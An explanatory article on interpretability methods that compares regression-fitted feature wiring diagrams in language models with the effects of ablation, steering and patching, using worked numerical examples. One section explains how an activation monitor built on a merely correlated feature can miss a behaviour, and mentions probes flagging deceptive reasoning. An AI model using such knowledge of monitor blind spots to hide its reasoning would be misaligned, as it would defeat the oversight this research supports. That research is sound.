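# When regression-based feature wiring diagrams disagree with interventional effects

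## What are a feature wiring diagram and an interventional effect?

A feature wiring diagram is a directed graph of influences inside a neural network. Its nodes are features, which are directions or units in the network that an interpretability method treats as single variables, usually with a meaning people can understand. Each edge runs from an earlier feature to a later one, and its weight represents how strongly the first influences the second. An interventional effect is the change in a later feature, or in the network's output, when a researcher sets or shifts the value of an earlier feature and lets the rest of the computation run.

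Ideally, the diagram predicts the effect of an intervention. If the edge from feature A to feature B has weight 2, raising A by one unit should raise B by about two. But researchers can draw the diagram without intervening on the network, by recording features on ordinary text and fitting a regression. A diagram made this way can have a strong edge from A to B even when changing A has no effect on B.

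This topic is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations. Researchers first inspected single neurons and later traced circuits, the subgraphs of a network that produce a given behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the next step to mid-2024, when feature extraction reached models with billions of parameters.

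### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token's position in the text, the model carries a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way for a particular input. They change from text to text, unlike the weights, which stay the same once training ends.

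A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately, and its units are what people usually mean by the network's neurons. Neither part replaces the list of numbers. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back. The name for this running sum is the residual stream, and the picture of it as a channel that all layers share comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation, the update that Barez and colleagues give is

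$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any layer equals the token's embedding (its initial list of numbers) plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far.

Layer 20 can read what layer 3 wrote to the residual stream, so an edge in a wiring diagram can skip all the layers between them. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so the same fact about the text can show up in activations from many layers. We should therefore expect strong correlations among a transformer's activations.

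### From neurons to features

Single neurons make poor nodes because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The raw coordinates of the residual stream are also poor nodes, because no single coordinate has a special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

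The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so the extra features must take directions that overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference stays tolerable if few features are nonzero at once. Superposition may not be the only cause, because, as Shi and colleagues also note, neurons look polysemantic whenever perpendicular feature directions don't line up with the neuron axes, even when the network has no more features than dimensions.

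A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used an encoder that computes how active each feature $i$ is,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation,

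$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix, is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. Training makes the sum of two quantities small on average: the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, and a penalty $\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$ that pushes most of the feature activations to zero. The factor $\|d_i\|$ closes a loophole, since without it training could lower the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long.

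The dictionaries are large. The GPT-2 SAEs in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers, or roughly 43 features per number. The largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, has about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 of these were active on an average token, and about 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One feature in this dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in text and to images of it.

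An SAE never reproduces activations perfectly, and the part it misses is called the reconstruction error. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the error could account for up to 35%. The network still computes with this error, but a diagram whose nodes are all features leaves it out. Features can also come from other methods, such as transcoders, which are sparse models that predict a layer's output from its input. Whatever the method, a feature can have a clear description in words without the network using it, as Shi and colleagues warn.

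### Edges from regression

The edges of a feature wiring diagram should capture which features activate which. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives a simple example, in which connections between features lead the model to continue the text "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball". A list of the active features would not explain this continuation.

Finding that out by hand is slow. Between two layers with 32,000 features each there are about a billion possible edges. Regression is cheap by comparison, because it needs only observational data, that is, activations from the network as it runs unmodified on a set of inputs. A regression coefficient is the average difference in the later feature that goes with a one-unit difference in the earlier feature, across the recorded inputs. For a single earlier feature $f$ and a later feature $g$ it is

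$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, g)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

When a regression includes several earlier features, each coefficient describes the difference associated with one feature when the others have the same values.

With thousands of candidate features, ordinary regression would give nearly all of them some nonzero weight. The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. For $M$ recorded inputs, and with every variable centred on its mean, it picks the coefficients $a_j$ that minimise

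$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(g^{(m)} - \sum_j a_j f_j^{(m)}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer edges. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) build their CircuitLasso method on this formula in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Both formulas compare different inputs rather than changing a feature while the input stays the same.

### Changing a feature by hand

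Researchers make such changes in a few standard ways. Ablation removes a feature by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activation vector to strengthen or weaken the feature by a chosen amount. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The prompts have the same language and form, so patching an activation that encodes only those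 properties doesn't change the output. Ablation doesn't control for shared properties in this way, because removing an activation disturbs the output if the model needs it for anything, even for encoding that the sentence is in English.

All of these interventions fit one description. Let $H$ be the activation, $F(H)$ the output that the rest of the network computes from it, and $\Delta$ the edit. The effect on one input is

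$$F(H + \Delta) - F(H),$$

and researchers often average it over many inputs. In a real network one must also decide whether to count the influence along a single edge or along all routes together, the direct effect or the total effect. The next example is too small for the choice to matter.

### Two identical coordinates

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a simple example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. The activation $H$ has two coordinates, $H_1$ and $H_2$. On each input, both equal the same number $X$, so $H = (X, X)$. The output $F(H) = H_2$ depends only on the second coordinate.

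Regress the output on $H_1$. The output is $X$ and $H_1$ is $X$, so the coefficient is $\mathrm{Cov}(X,X)/\mathrm{Var}(X) = 1$. The fit is perfect, and the diagram gets an edge of weight 1 from $H_1$ to the output. Now steer, by adding 1 to one coordinate and leaving the other alone:

| Input value $X$ | Output, unmodified | Output after adding 1 to $H_1$ | Output after adding 1 to $H_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
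| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Changing $H_1$ has no effect, even though its regression slope is 1. A regression on $H_2$ alone would also give a slope of 1, which correctly matches the effect of changing $H_2$.

More data will not help, because every recorded activation lies on the line $H_1 = H_2$ and the edit moves the activation off that line. A network that reads only $H_1$, or one that averages the two coordinates, would produce the same recordings as the network above, yet adding 1 to $H_1$ would change the output by 1 in the first and by one half in the second. Fitting a Lasso to both coordinates has the same problem. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0, of 0 and 0.9, or of 0.45 and 0.45 all fit the recordings equally well and incur the same penalty, so which of them it returns depends on the algorithm. A single intervention would reveal the effect, as would inspecting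 the weights of this tiny network.

Exact copies are an extreme case, but similar cases do occur. Guo and colleagues point out that an SAE can spread one concept over several features whose activations depend on each other. If the copies are imperfect and the regression includes all of them, it can use at least some independent variation to separate them. A regression that leaves out the one that matters attributes its influence to the others, as happened with $H_1$ here.

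### What this means for editing and monitoring

Guo and colleagues write that with SAE features, "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." People usually find a feature because its activity correlates with some behaviour, then ablate it or steer with it to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues show how this can go wrong in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked candidate features by an importance score computed from recorded activations. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times larger. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured such contrasts, so it is not evidence of how common these reversals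 are.

If someone edits a model by deleting $H_1$ to remove an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour will remain, but a test that checks only whether $H_1$ is inactive will still pass.

Monitoring is less demanding, at least at first, because a monitor only has to detect a behaviour, and a correlation can be enough for that. As long as the two coordinates agree, $H_1$ is a perfect indicator of the output. But an unusual kind of input or further training can make them differ. Then $H_2$ can drive the output while $H_1$ stays inactive, and a monitor that reads $H_1$ misses the behaviour. We cannot tell from the original recordings which coordinate was safer to monitor.

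*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has become more worried about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the model's thinking now happens without appearing in either. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly, and it also investigates why models misbehaved in particular incidents. These investigations need to identify what caused the misbehaviour, rather than a feature that merely accompanied it. Causal questions remain even when a detector appears to work. Barez and colleagues hold that when a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, flags deceptive reasoning, a targeted intervention is still needed to find out whether the flag was a false alarm.

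## How is a wiring diagram fitted by sparse regression?

The two-coordinate example needed one regression with one predictor. A language model with a sparse autoencoder at every layer has tens of thousands of candidate predictors for each of tens of thousands of later features. The forum post *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* (2023) tried this on a small scale, with a penalised linear map from the SAE features before an MLP to those after it in Pythia-70M, a small open model. One of the later features came out as

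$$g = 0.26\, f_{\text{former}} + 0.23\, f_{\text{old}} + 0.10\, f_{\text{young}},$$

where each $f$ is a feature that responds to the word in its subscript. Each weight is an edge. The later feature responds to any of the three words, and about half as strongly to "young" as to the others. The post describes its results as correlational.

CircuitLasso, which Yin and colleagues published in June 2026, applies the same idea across a whole network.

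### Recording the data

Yin and colleagues run the network on $M$ inputs, record the activations of variables (neurons or SAE features) at $L$ chosen places, and average each variable over the tokens of each input. For their feature diagram of GPT-2 small, they used the outputs of all 12 layers, a public 32,768-feature SAE for each layer, and 8,551 sentences from CoLA. CoLA is a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as acceptable English or not.

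Averaging over tokens makes every variable depend on sentence length. In "He said that himself was hungry", a final-layer feature for words ending in "-self" has an activation of 1.35 at "himself" and zero at the other seven tokens, so the regression receives the value 0.17. In "Kiss himself", the peak is only a little higher, at 1.53, but the sentence has five tokens, so the value is 0.31. Averaging also makes two features that respond to different words in the same sentence look as if they were active together.

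### One equation for the whole network

Put the recordings in a matrix $X$ with one row per variable and one column per input. CircuitLasso models every variable as a weighted sum of the others plus a remainder:

$$X = A^\top X + \varepsilon.$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from variable $i$ to variable $j$. To find $A$, the method minimises the squared remainder plus the Lasso penalty,

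$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ sums the squares of all entries and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums their absolute values.

This needs a restriction, because otherwise every variable could predict itself perfectly. It could also produce loops, in which A drives B and B drives A. General methods for learning causal graphs from data have to rule out loops during the search, which is hard. CircuitLasso avoids the problem by taking the order of the variables from the network. Earlier layers come before later ones, and within a layer attention comes before the MLP. With three blocks of variables in that order, the matrix is

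$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & A_{12} & A_{13} \\ 0 & 0 & A_{23} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros stay fixed throughout the fit. They rule out backward edges, and also edges between two variables in the same block.

The problem now splits into one Lasso per block, each with all the earlier blocks as predictors. Yin and colleagues solve these with FISTA, a standard iterative algorithm. At each step FISTA moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the squared error, then shrinks each of them by a small amount $\tau$:

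$$a \;\to\; \mathrm{sign}(a)\,\max(|a| - \tau,\, 0).$$

Any coefficient smaller than $\tau$ in magnitude becomes exactly zero, which makes the diagram sparse. FISTA also carries over some momentum from the previous step, so cutting the distance from the optimum a hundredfold takes only about ten times as many steps. Before fitting, the predictors are rescaled to equal length so that the penalty doesn't depend on a feature's units, and the coefficients are converted back afterwards.

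### SAE features, one pair of layers at a time

For SAE features the full matrix would be enormous, so CircuitLasso fits one pair of layers at a time. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the features of an earlier and a later layer, it solves

$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = \arg\min_{A} \|Z_j - A^\top Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1.$$

The diagram for GPT-2 small uses 11 fitted matrices, one for each pair of consecutive layers. It therefore has no edges that skip a layer. If layer 9 reads something that layer 3 wrote to the residual stream, the influence can appear only as a chain through features in the layers between.

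Each later feature has 32,768 possible coefficients but only 8,551 sentences to fit them to. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the recordings equally well, so the penalty determines which set is chosen.

A last regression connects the features to a target $y$:

$$\hat{A}_{i,y} = \arg\min_{A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y, A^\top Z_i) + \lambda \|A\|_1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is a prediction loss, such as cross-entropy for a yes-or-no target. For CoLA, $y$ is whether the sentence is acceptable. GPT-2 small doesn't output such a judgement, so the final edges belong to a sparse linear classifier that sits on top of the network.

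### Choosing the penalty

Yin and colleagues chose $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ because it gave this classifier its best accuracy on held-out sentences, 72.8%. With no penalty, the classifier overfit, reaching 99.4% accuracy on its training sentences but 71.1% on held-out ones.

The choice of penalty strength greatly changes the diagram but has little effect on accuracy. A penalty five times as large reduced the sum of the absolute coefficients from about 9,258 to 1,899 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Under the heaviest penalty, the sum was 0.5 and accuracy was still 69.1%, about the same as calling every sentence acceptable. Even at the chosen setting, 14% of the features, or about 4,600, have coefficients above 0.41 (the largest is 12.3). This comparison covers only the edges into the label, so it does not show how many edges there should be between one layer and the next.

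The 2023 post plotted prediction error against total weight and picked a penalty near the bend in the curve. Another forum post, *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, filtered edges by how often they recurred across samples. It fitted a Lasso for each feature within one layer of Gemma 2 27B, repeated this on 30 random samples, and did the same with shuffled activations as a control. About 204,600 edges appeared in at least one sample, but the shuffled data implied that about 196,300 would appear by chance. About 57,000 edges appeared at least twice, compared with 2,000 expected by chance.

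Almost all the edges in a single fit on a small sample can be due to chance. Refitting removes most of these, but it doesn't remove edges that come from a stable correlation, such as the edge from $H_1$.

### Tracing parents backward

Yin and colleagues read the diagram starting at the output, where they pick the final-layer features with the largest coefficients in $\hat{A}_{L,y}$. To explain a single sentence, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's activation on that sentence and pick the features with the largest products.

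They name a feature by looking at the words that activate it, then check the name by editing a sentence. When they replace "himself" with "him", the activation of the "-self" feature falls from 1.35 to zero. This supports the name but is not evidence for any particular edge, because changing a word changes activations throughout the network.

Next they look up the feature's parents, which are the features in the previous layer with the largest coefficients, and repeat this layer by layer. For a single sentence, they also allow the gradient of the later feature in place of the regression coefficient. The "-self" feature in layer 12 leads back to "-self" features in layers 11, 10, 9 and 8. The resulting tree is incomplete because the authors chose which roots and parents to show for readability and set no fixed threshold.

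The tree also has an edge from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. The authors call this a spurious correlation and think it probably arises because the two concepts often occur in the same sentence, such as "He said that himself was hungry" in their data. Averaging over tokens removes the information the regression would need to detect that the two features respond to different words.

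### Edge attribution patching and the cost comparison

The main alternatives to regression estimate the effects of interventions. Activation patching can test a single edge, for example by replacing its value on the clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", with its value on a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". But each edge needs its own run, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLPs (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

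Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these runs with one approximation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the loss $L$ as a linear function of the edge's activation $e$:

$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

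A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The method then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$.

This is an attribution, so it can also mispredict the intervention's effect. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP scores and real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). If the loss is flat at the clean prompt, the gradient is zero even when the full change would have a large effect. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. They use $m = 5$, which in theory takes five times as long as EAP.

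CircuitLasso needs no backward passes. Both methods run the network forward once per input to record activations. Beyond that, Yin and colleagues count one more forward and one backward pass for EAP-IG, and the cost of the Lasso for CircuitLasso. For neurons, the Lasso costs on the order of

$$\frac{M L(L-1)\, d^2}{2\sqrt{\epsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons at each recorded place and $\epsilon$ is how far from the optimum the fit may stop. If the prompts have $n$ tokens, with $n$ much smaller than $d$, regression is cheaper when

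$$n > \frac{L(L-1)}{24\, S\,(2+f)\sqrt{\epsilon}}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of layers in the network and $f$ is the factor by which the MLP widens the activation (4 in GPT-2). When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the condition becomes $n > \sqrt{L(L-1)d/(24S\sqrt{\epsilon})}$.

Long prompts favour regression because they increase the compute needed for every pass through the network, while the Lasso uses only token averages. Recording at many places favours EAP-IG because the Lasso's compute grows roughly with the square of $L$, the number of places. For GPT-2 small with 12 recorded places, regression takes less compute than EAP-IG on prompts longer than about 75 tokens at $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, or 8 tokens at $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$. These thresholds are rough because the analysis drops constant factors. It also counts one gradient computation for EAP-IG where Hanna and colleagues use five, and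 correcting this would lower the thresholds about fivefold.

None of this carries over to SAE features. One pair of layers then takes compute on the order of $MD^2/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and with $D = 32{,}768$ features in place of 768 neurons, $D^2$ is about 1,800 times $d^2$. For the 11 layer pairs of GPT-2 small, again with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, regression takes less compute than the extra forward and backward pass only for prompts of more than 8,000 tokens, and GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024. But the comparison is no longer like for like, because one backward pass gives the gradient of one number, such as the loss, and a diagram with edges into thousands of later features needs many such gradients.

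CircuitLasso was faster in every reported timing comparison. On 17 benchmark tasks with neurons as nodes, it took 16.3 seconds on average, against 33.7 for EAP and 49.1 for EAP-IG, with similar accuracy. With SAE features from Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds, against 908 for SHIFT, a method based on interventions. The SAE task was much smaller than fitting a full diagram, because it regressed a label on the features of a single layer and so had only $D$ coefficients to fit instead of $D^2$.

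### What the authors claim for the fit

Yin and colleagues call their linear model a surrogate for the network's nonlinear computation. They use it to find a "dependency skeleton", which is the set of components that influence one another and the direction of each influence. They treat $\varepsilon$ as linearization error rather than random noise, because a network always gives the same activations for the same prompt. Linearization error is the gap between what a component computes and the best linear prediction of it from earlier components.

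Some theorems let one read causes off a linear model, but they assume that the model includes every common cause, the noise is well behaved, and the relationships are linear. The authors say these assumptions hold only approximately in a transformer, and they don't rely on the theorems. The residual stream carries contributions that the linear model leaves out, and the SAE misses part of each activation. The authors warn that edge weights are not exact causal effects and serve "to rank dependencies for selection, not to quantify them."

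The skeleton can be wrong as well as the weights. The authors argue that where the network has a real dependency, the linear coefficient will generally be nonzero. That is a reason to expect real edges to appear in the diagram, but not to think that the edges in the diagram are real, and the coefficient of 1 on $H_1$ is a counterexample. They also call the skeleton conservative because the penalty removes weak dependencies whatever their origin, but it keeps a strong dependency even when it comes from an omitted component.

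Some methods for learning causal graphs have been criticized for doing well on synthetic data only because sorting the variables by variance happens to put them in the right order. CircuitLasso can't benefit from this, since the network's architecture fixes the order. That order determines the direction of any edge, but not which edges exist.

The paper isn't entirely consistent with its own warning. An appendix describes each coefficient as "the direct influence of a parent SAE feature on a child node". The authors then ablate edges by setting coefficients to zero in the linear model, without modifying GPT-2. This shows what the fitted model depends on.

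### Two other fits between layers

Regression can also remove what one layer merely passes on to the next. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit an affine map, a matrix plus a constant, from the whole activation $h^{(m)}$ at one selected layer to the activation at the next. They then train the later layer's SAE on the part that the map fails to predict:

$$r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - \left(A_m h^{(m)} + c_m\right).$$

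The fit uses a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. The later activation is reconstructed as the sum of the SAE's output and the map applied to the earlier layer's reconstruction. Information that persists across layers, like the "-self" concept in layers 8 to 12 of GPT-2, should then be captured mostly by the map rather than by a new feature at every layer.

In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the activations at several layers with these reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia-1.4B, however, ordinary SAEs were usually better for removing an unwanted attribute by ablation. Poduval and colleagues also suggest that the map directly shows how a linear edit at one layer appears at the next. Since the map comes from unmodified runs, this claim needs the same check as an edge from CircuitLasso.

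CircuitLasso takes its features as given. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, instead train each layer's features to predict those of the next. They start at the final layer, where they train features to reproduce the model's output distribution, and work backward. At each earlier layer, an encoder picks 32 active features and a decoder uses them to predict the next layer's activation. The next layer's frozen encoder then turns that prediction into features. Training reduces the difference between these predicted features and the features of the real activation.

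The diagram then comes from the trained weights, as the product of one layer's decoder and the next layer's encoder:

$$M^{(t)} = W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)} W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

Kaneko and colleagues call an entry of this matrix a potential linear coupling "rather than an exact causal contribution", because it leaves out the biases and the rule that selects the active features.

In one control experiment, they trained a direct matrix from one layer's features to the next layer's, much as CircuitLasso does, except that the earlier features could also change during training. The diagram looked very clean. On average, the five strongest edges out of a feature held 77% of its total weight, compared with 54% for the main method. But the earlier layer's feature scores, before the selection of active features, explained only 31% of the variance of the later layer's scores, compared with 59% for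 the main method and 32% for assuming that the activation stays the same from one layer to the next.

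## Which causal effect should a regression coefficient be compared with?

A regression can give an edge a weight of 0.3 while an intervention on the same feature gives 0.8. Both numbers can be correct if they have different estimands, the exact quantities they are meant to measure. The phrase "the effect of feature A on feature B" leaves five choices open. The effect can be direct or total. The edit can shift A slightly or remove it, stay the same on every prompt or vary by prompt, and cover one token position or all of them. The result can describe one prompt or an average over many.

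### Direct and total effects

Suppose a network has an early feature $x_1$, a later feature $x_2$ and an output $y$, with

$$x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + u, \qquad y = 0.3\,x_1 + 1.0\,x_2.$$

Both features have variance 1, and $u$ is a part of $x_2$ that is independent of $x_1$. The early feature influences $y$ along two routes, one straight to $y$ and one through $x_2$. Write $\mathrm{do}(x_1 = a)$ for setting $x_1$ to $a$ by hand. The total effect of one more unit of $x_1$ counts both routes:

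$$E[y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_1 = a+1)] - E[y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_1 = a)] = 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.8.$$

The direct effect keeps $x_2$ at some value $b$ throughout:

$$E[y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_1 = a+1,\, x_2 = b)] - E[y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_1 = a,\, x_2 = b)] = 0.3.$$

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, describes the first as intervening on a node and the second as intervening on an edge.

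Three regressions are possible here. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2) = 0.5$, they give these coefficients:

| Regression | Coefficient | Matching effect |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ on $x_1$ | $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$ | total effect of $x_1$ |
| $y$ on $x_2$ | $0.3 \times 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.15$ | none |
| $y$ on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.3 and 1.0 | direct effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |

A diagram drawn from the last regression gives $x_1$ an edge of 0.3, its direct effect, whereas ablating $x_1$ measures its total effect of 0.8 per unit. The two agree once both measure the direct effect. The coefficient of 1.15 is wrong under either definition, because the direct and total effects of $x_2$ are both 1.0. The extra 0.15 is omitted-variable bias, which is influence of $x_1$ included in the coefficient of $x_2$.

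Whether an effect is direct also depends on which nodes the diagram includes. Without a node for $x_2$, the entire 0.8 effect of $x_1$ would be direct.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives, so it measures a total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can't show whether A acts on C only through B, or acts on C directly while B, which also reads A, boosts or cancels the signal. Path patching can separate these cases because it changes only what one component receives from another.

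Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the method with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a running sum:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The term $f_0(x)$ appears twice because the second layer reads it and it also goes straight to the output. To patch only the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$, one runs the network on another prompt $x_c$, saves $f_0(x_c)$, and inserts it in the first place only:

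$$f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The difference between this output and $G(x)$ is the effect of the edge. In the three-variable example, take a prompt with $x_1 = 1$ and another with $x_1 = 0$, both with $u = 0.2$:

| Route patched | $x_1$ as $y$ receives it | $x_2$ as $y$ receives it | $y$ | Drop in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | – |
| $x_1 \to y$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
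| $x_1 \to x_2 \to y$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Path patching along $x_1 \to y$ therefore matches the regression on both features. In a larger network, the two match only if the regression includes every input to the receiver that correlates with the sender.

The effects along the two routes add up to the total effect only because the example is linear. If $y$ were $x_1 x_2$ with $x_2 = x_1$, lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0 along either route alone would take $y$ from 1 to 0, and patching both routes would have the same effect.

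In real networks, the indirect routes can matter a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the text, in a two-layer transformer. Their first hypothesis, that the information these heads copy comes straight from the token itself, accounted for 64.1% of the heads' effect on the loss. Also allowing routes through first-layer heads at the same token raised this to 86.2%.

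Studies that use the same name for their method may not all measure a direct effect. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a "total-effect" version, in which the components between sender and receiver can change in response to the patch. A high score then shows that the receiver depends on the sender, possibly through other heads.

The scores can also be in different units from the coefficients. Barez and colleagues define the score of an edge $e_{ij}$ on a prompt $x$ as

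$$s_{ij}(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x \text{ with } e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde h)\big),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the replacement value and $M$ is a metric on the network's final output. A regression coefficient describes the change in the receiving feature instead. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give a gradient estimate that shows how the two are related. For an earlier feature $u$, a later feature $v$ and an output metric $m$, it is

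$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial v} \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

Only the middle factor corresponds to a regression coefficient. An edge with a large coefficient gets a low score if the output hardly depends on $v$, or if $u$ is about the same on both prompts. When other nodes $k$ lie between $u$ and $v$, Marks and colleagues replace the middle factor with

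$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial u} - \sum_k \frac{\partial v}{\partial k}\frac{\partial k}{\partial u},$$

which removes the indirect routes. In the three-variable example this is $0.8 - 1.0 \times 0.5 = 0.3$.

### The size and form of the edit

Let $z$ be a feature's activation and $d$ its direction. A small shift measures the slope of the output along $d$, and full removal measures a finite change:

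$$\Gamma = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{F(H + \varepsilon d) - F(H)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad R = F(H - z d) - F(H).$$

If $F$ is linear, $R = -z\,\Gamma$ and the choice makes no difference. Guo and colleagues give a small example where it does. The activation is a single number $H$, the output is $H^2/4$, and the two prompts have $H = 0$ and $H = 2$. The outputs are 0 and 1, so the regression slope is 0.5. For the second prompt, this slope correctly predicts that removing the activation will lower the output by 1. But the derivative of the output at that prompt is 1, so the regression slope is only half the per-unit effect of a small shift there.

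In tests on language models, the regression slope had the right sign for nearly all features when steering by as much as a feature's highest recorded activation. At five times that size, the slope was off by more than half for most features.

Removal can itself mean several things, depending on what replaces the feature's value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list four options: the value from another random prompt, the value from an altered version of the same prompt, the dataset average, and zero. Marks and colleagues use the value from a partner prompt where they have one, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher", and zero otherwise. To compare a coefficient with the effect of any of these replacements, one has to multiply the coefficient by the actual change in the feature.

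Steering makes a fixed edit, $\Delta = \varepsilon d$, on every prompt. Ablation makes a prompt-dependent edit, $\Delta(H) = -z(H)\,d$, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. Their average effects, to first order, are

$$\varepsilon\,E[\Gamma] \qquad \text{and} \qquad -E[z\,\Gamma] = -E[z]\,E[\Gamma] - \mathrm{Cov}(z, \Gamma).$$

The covariance matters when a feature tends to be active where the network is sensitive to it. Suppose a feature has activation 2 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the output equals the activation on those prompts but doesn't depend on the feature on the others. The regression slope is 1. Ablation lowers the output by 0.2 on average, which is the slope times the average activation of 0.2. Steering by one unit raises the output by only 0.1 on average, because it has no effect on nine prompts in ten. The coefficient therefore predicts the ablation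 effect correctly but is ten times too large for steering. SAE features are rarely active, so this case is plausible. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was the larger of the two terms for a substantial share of the features they ablated.

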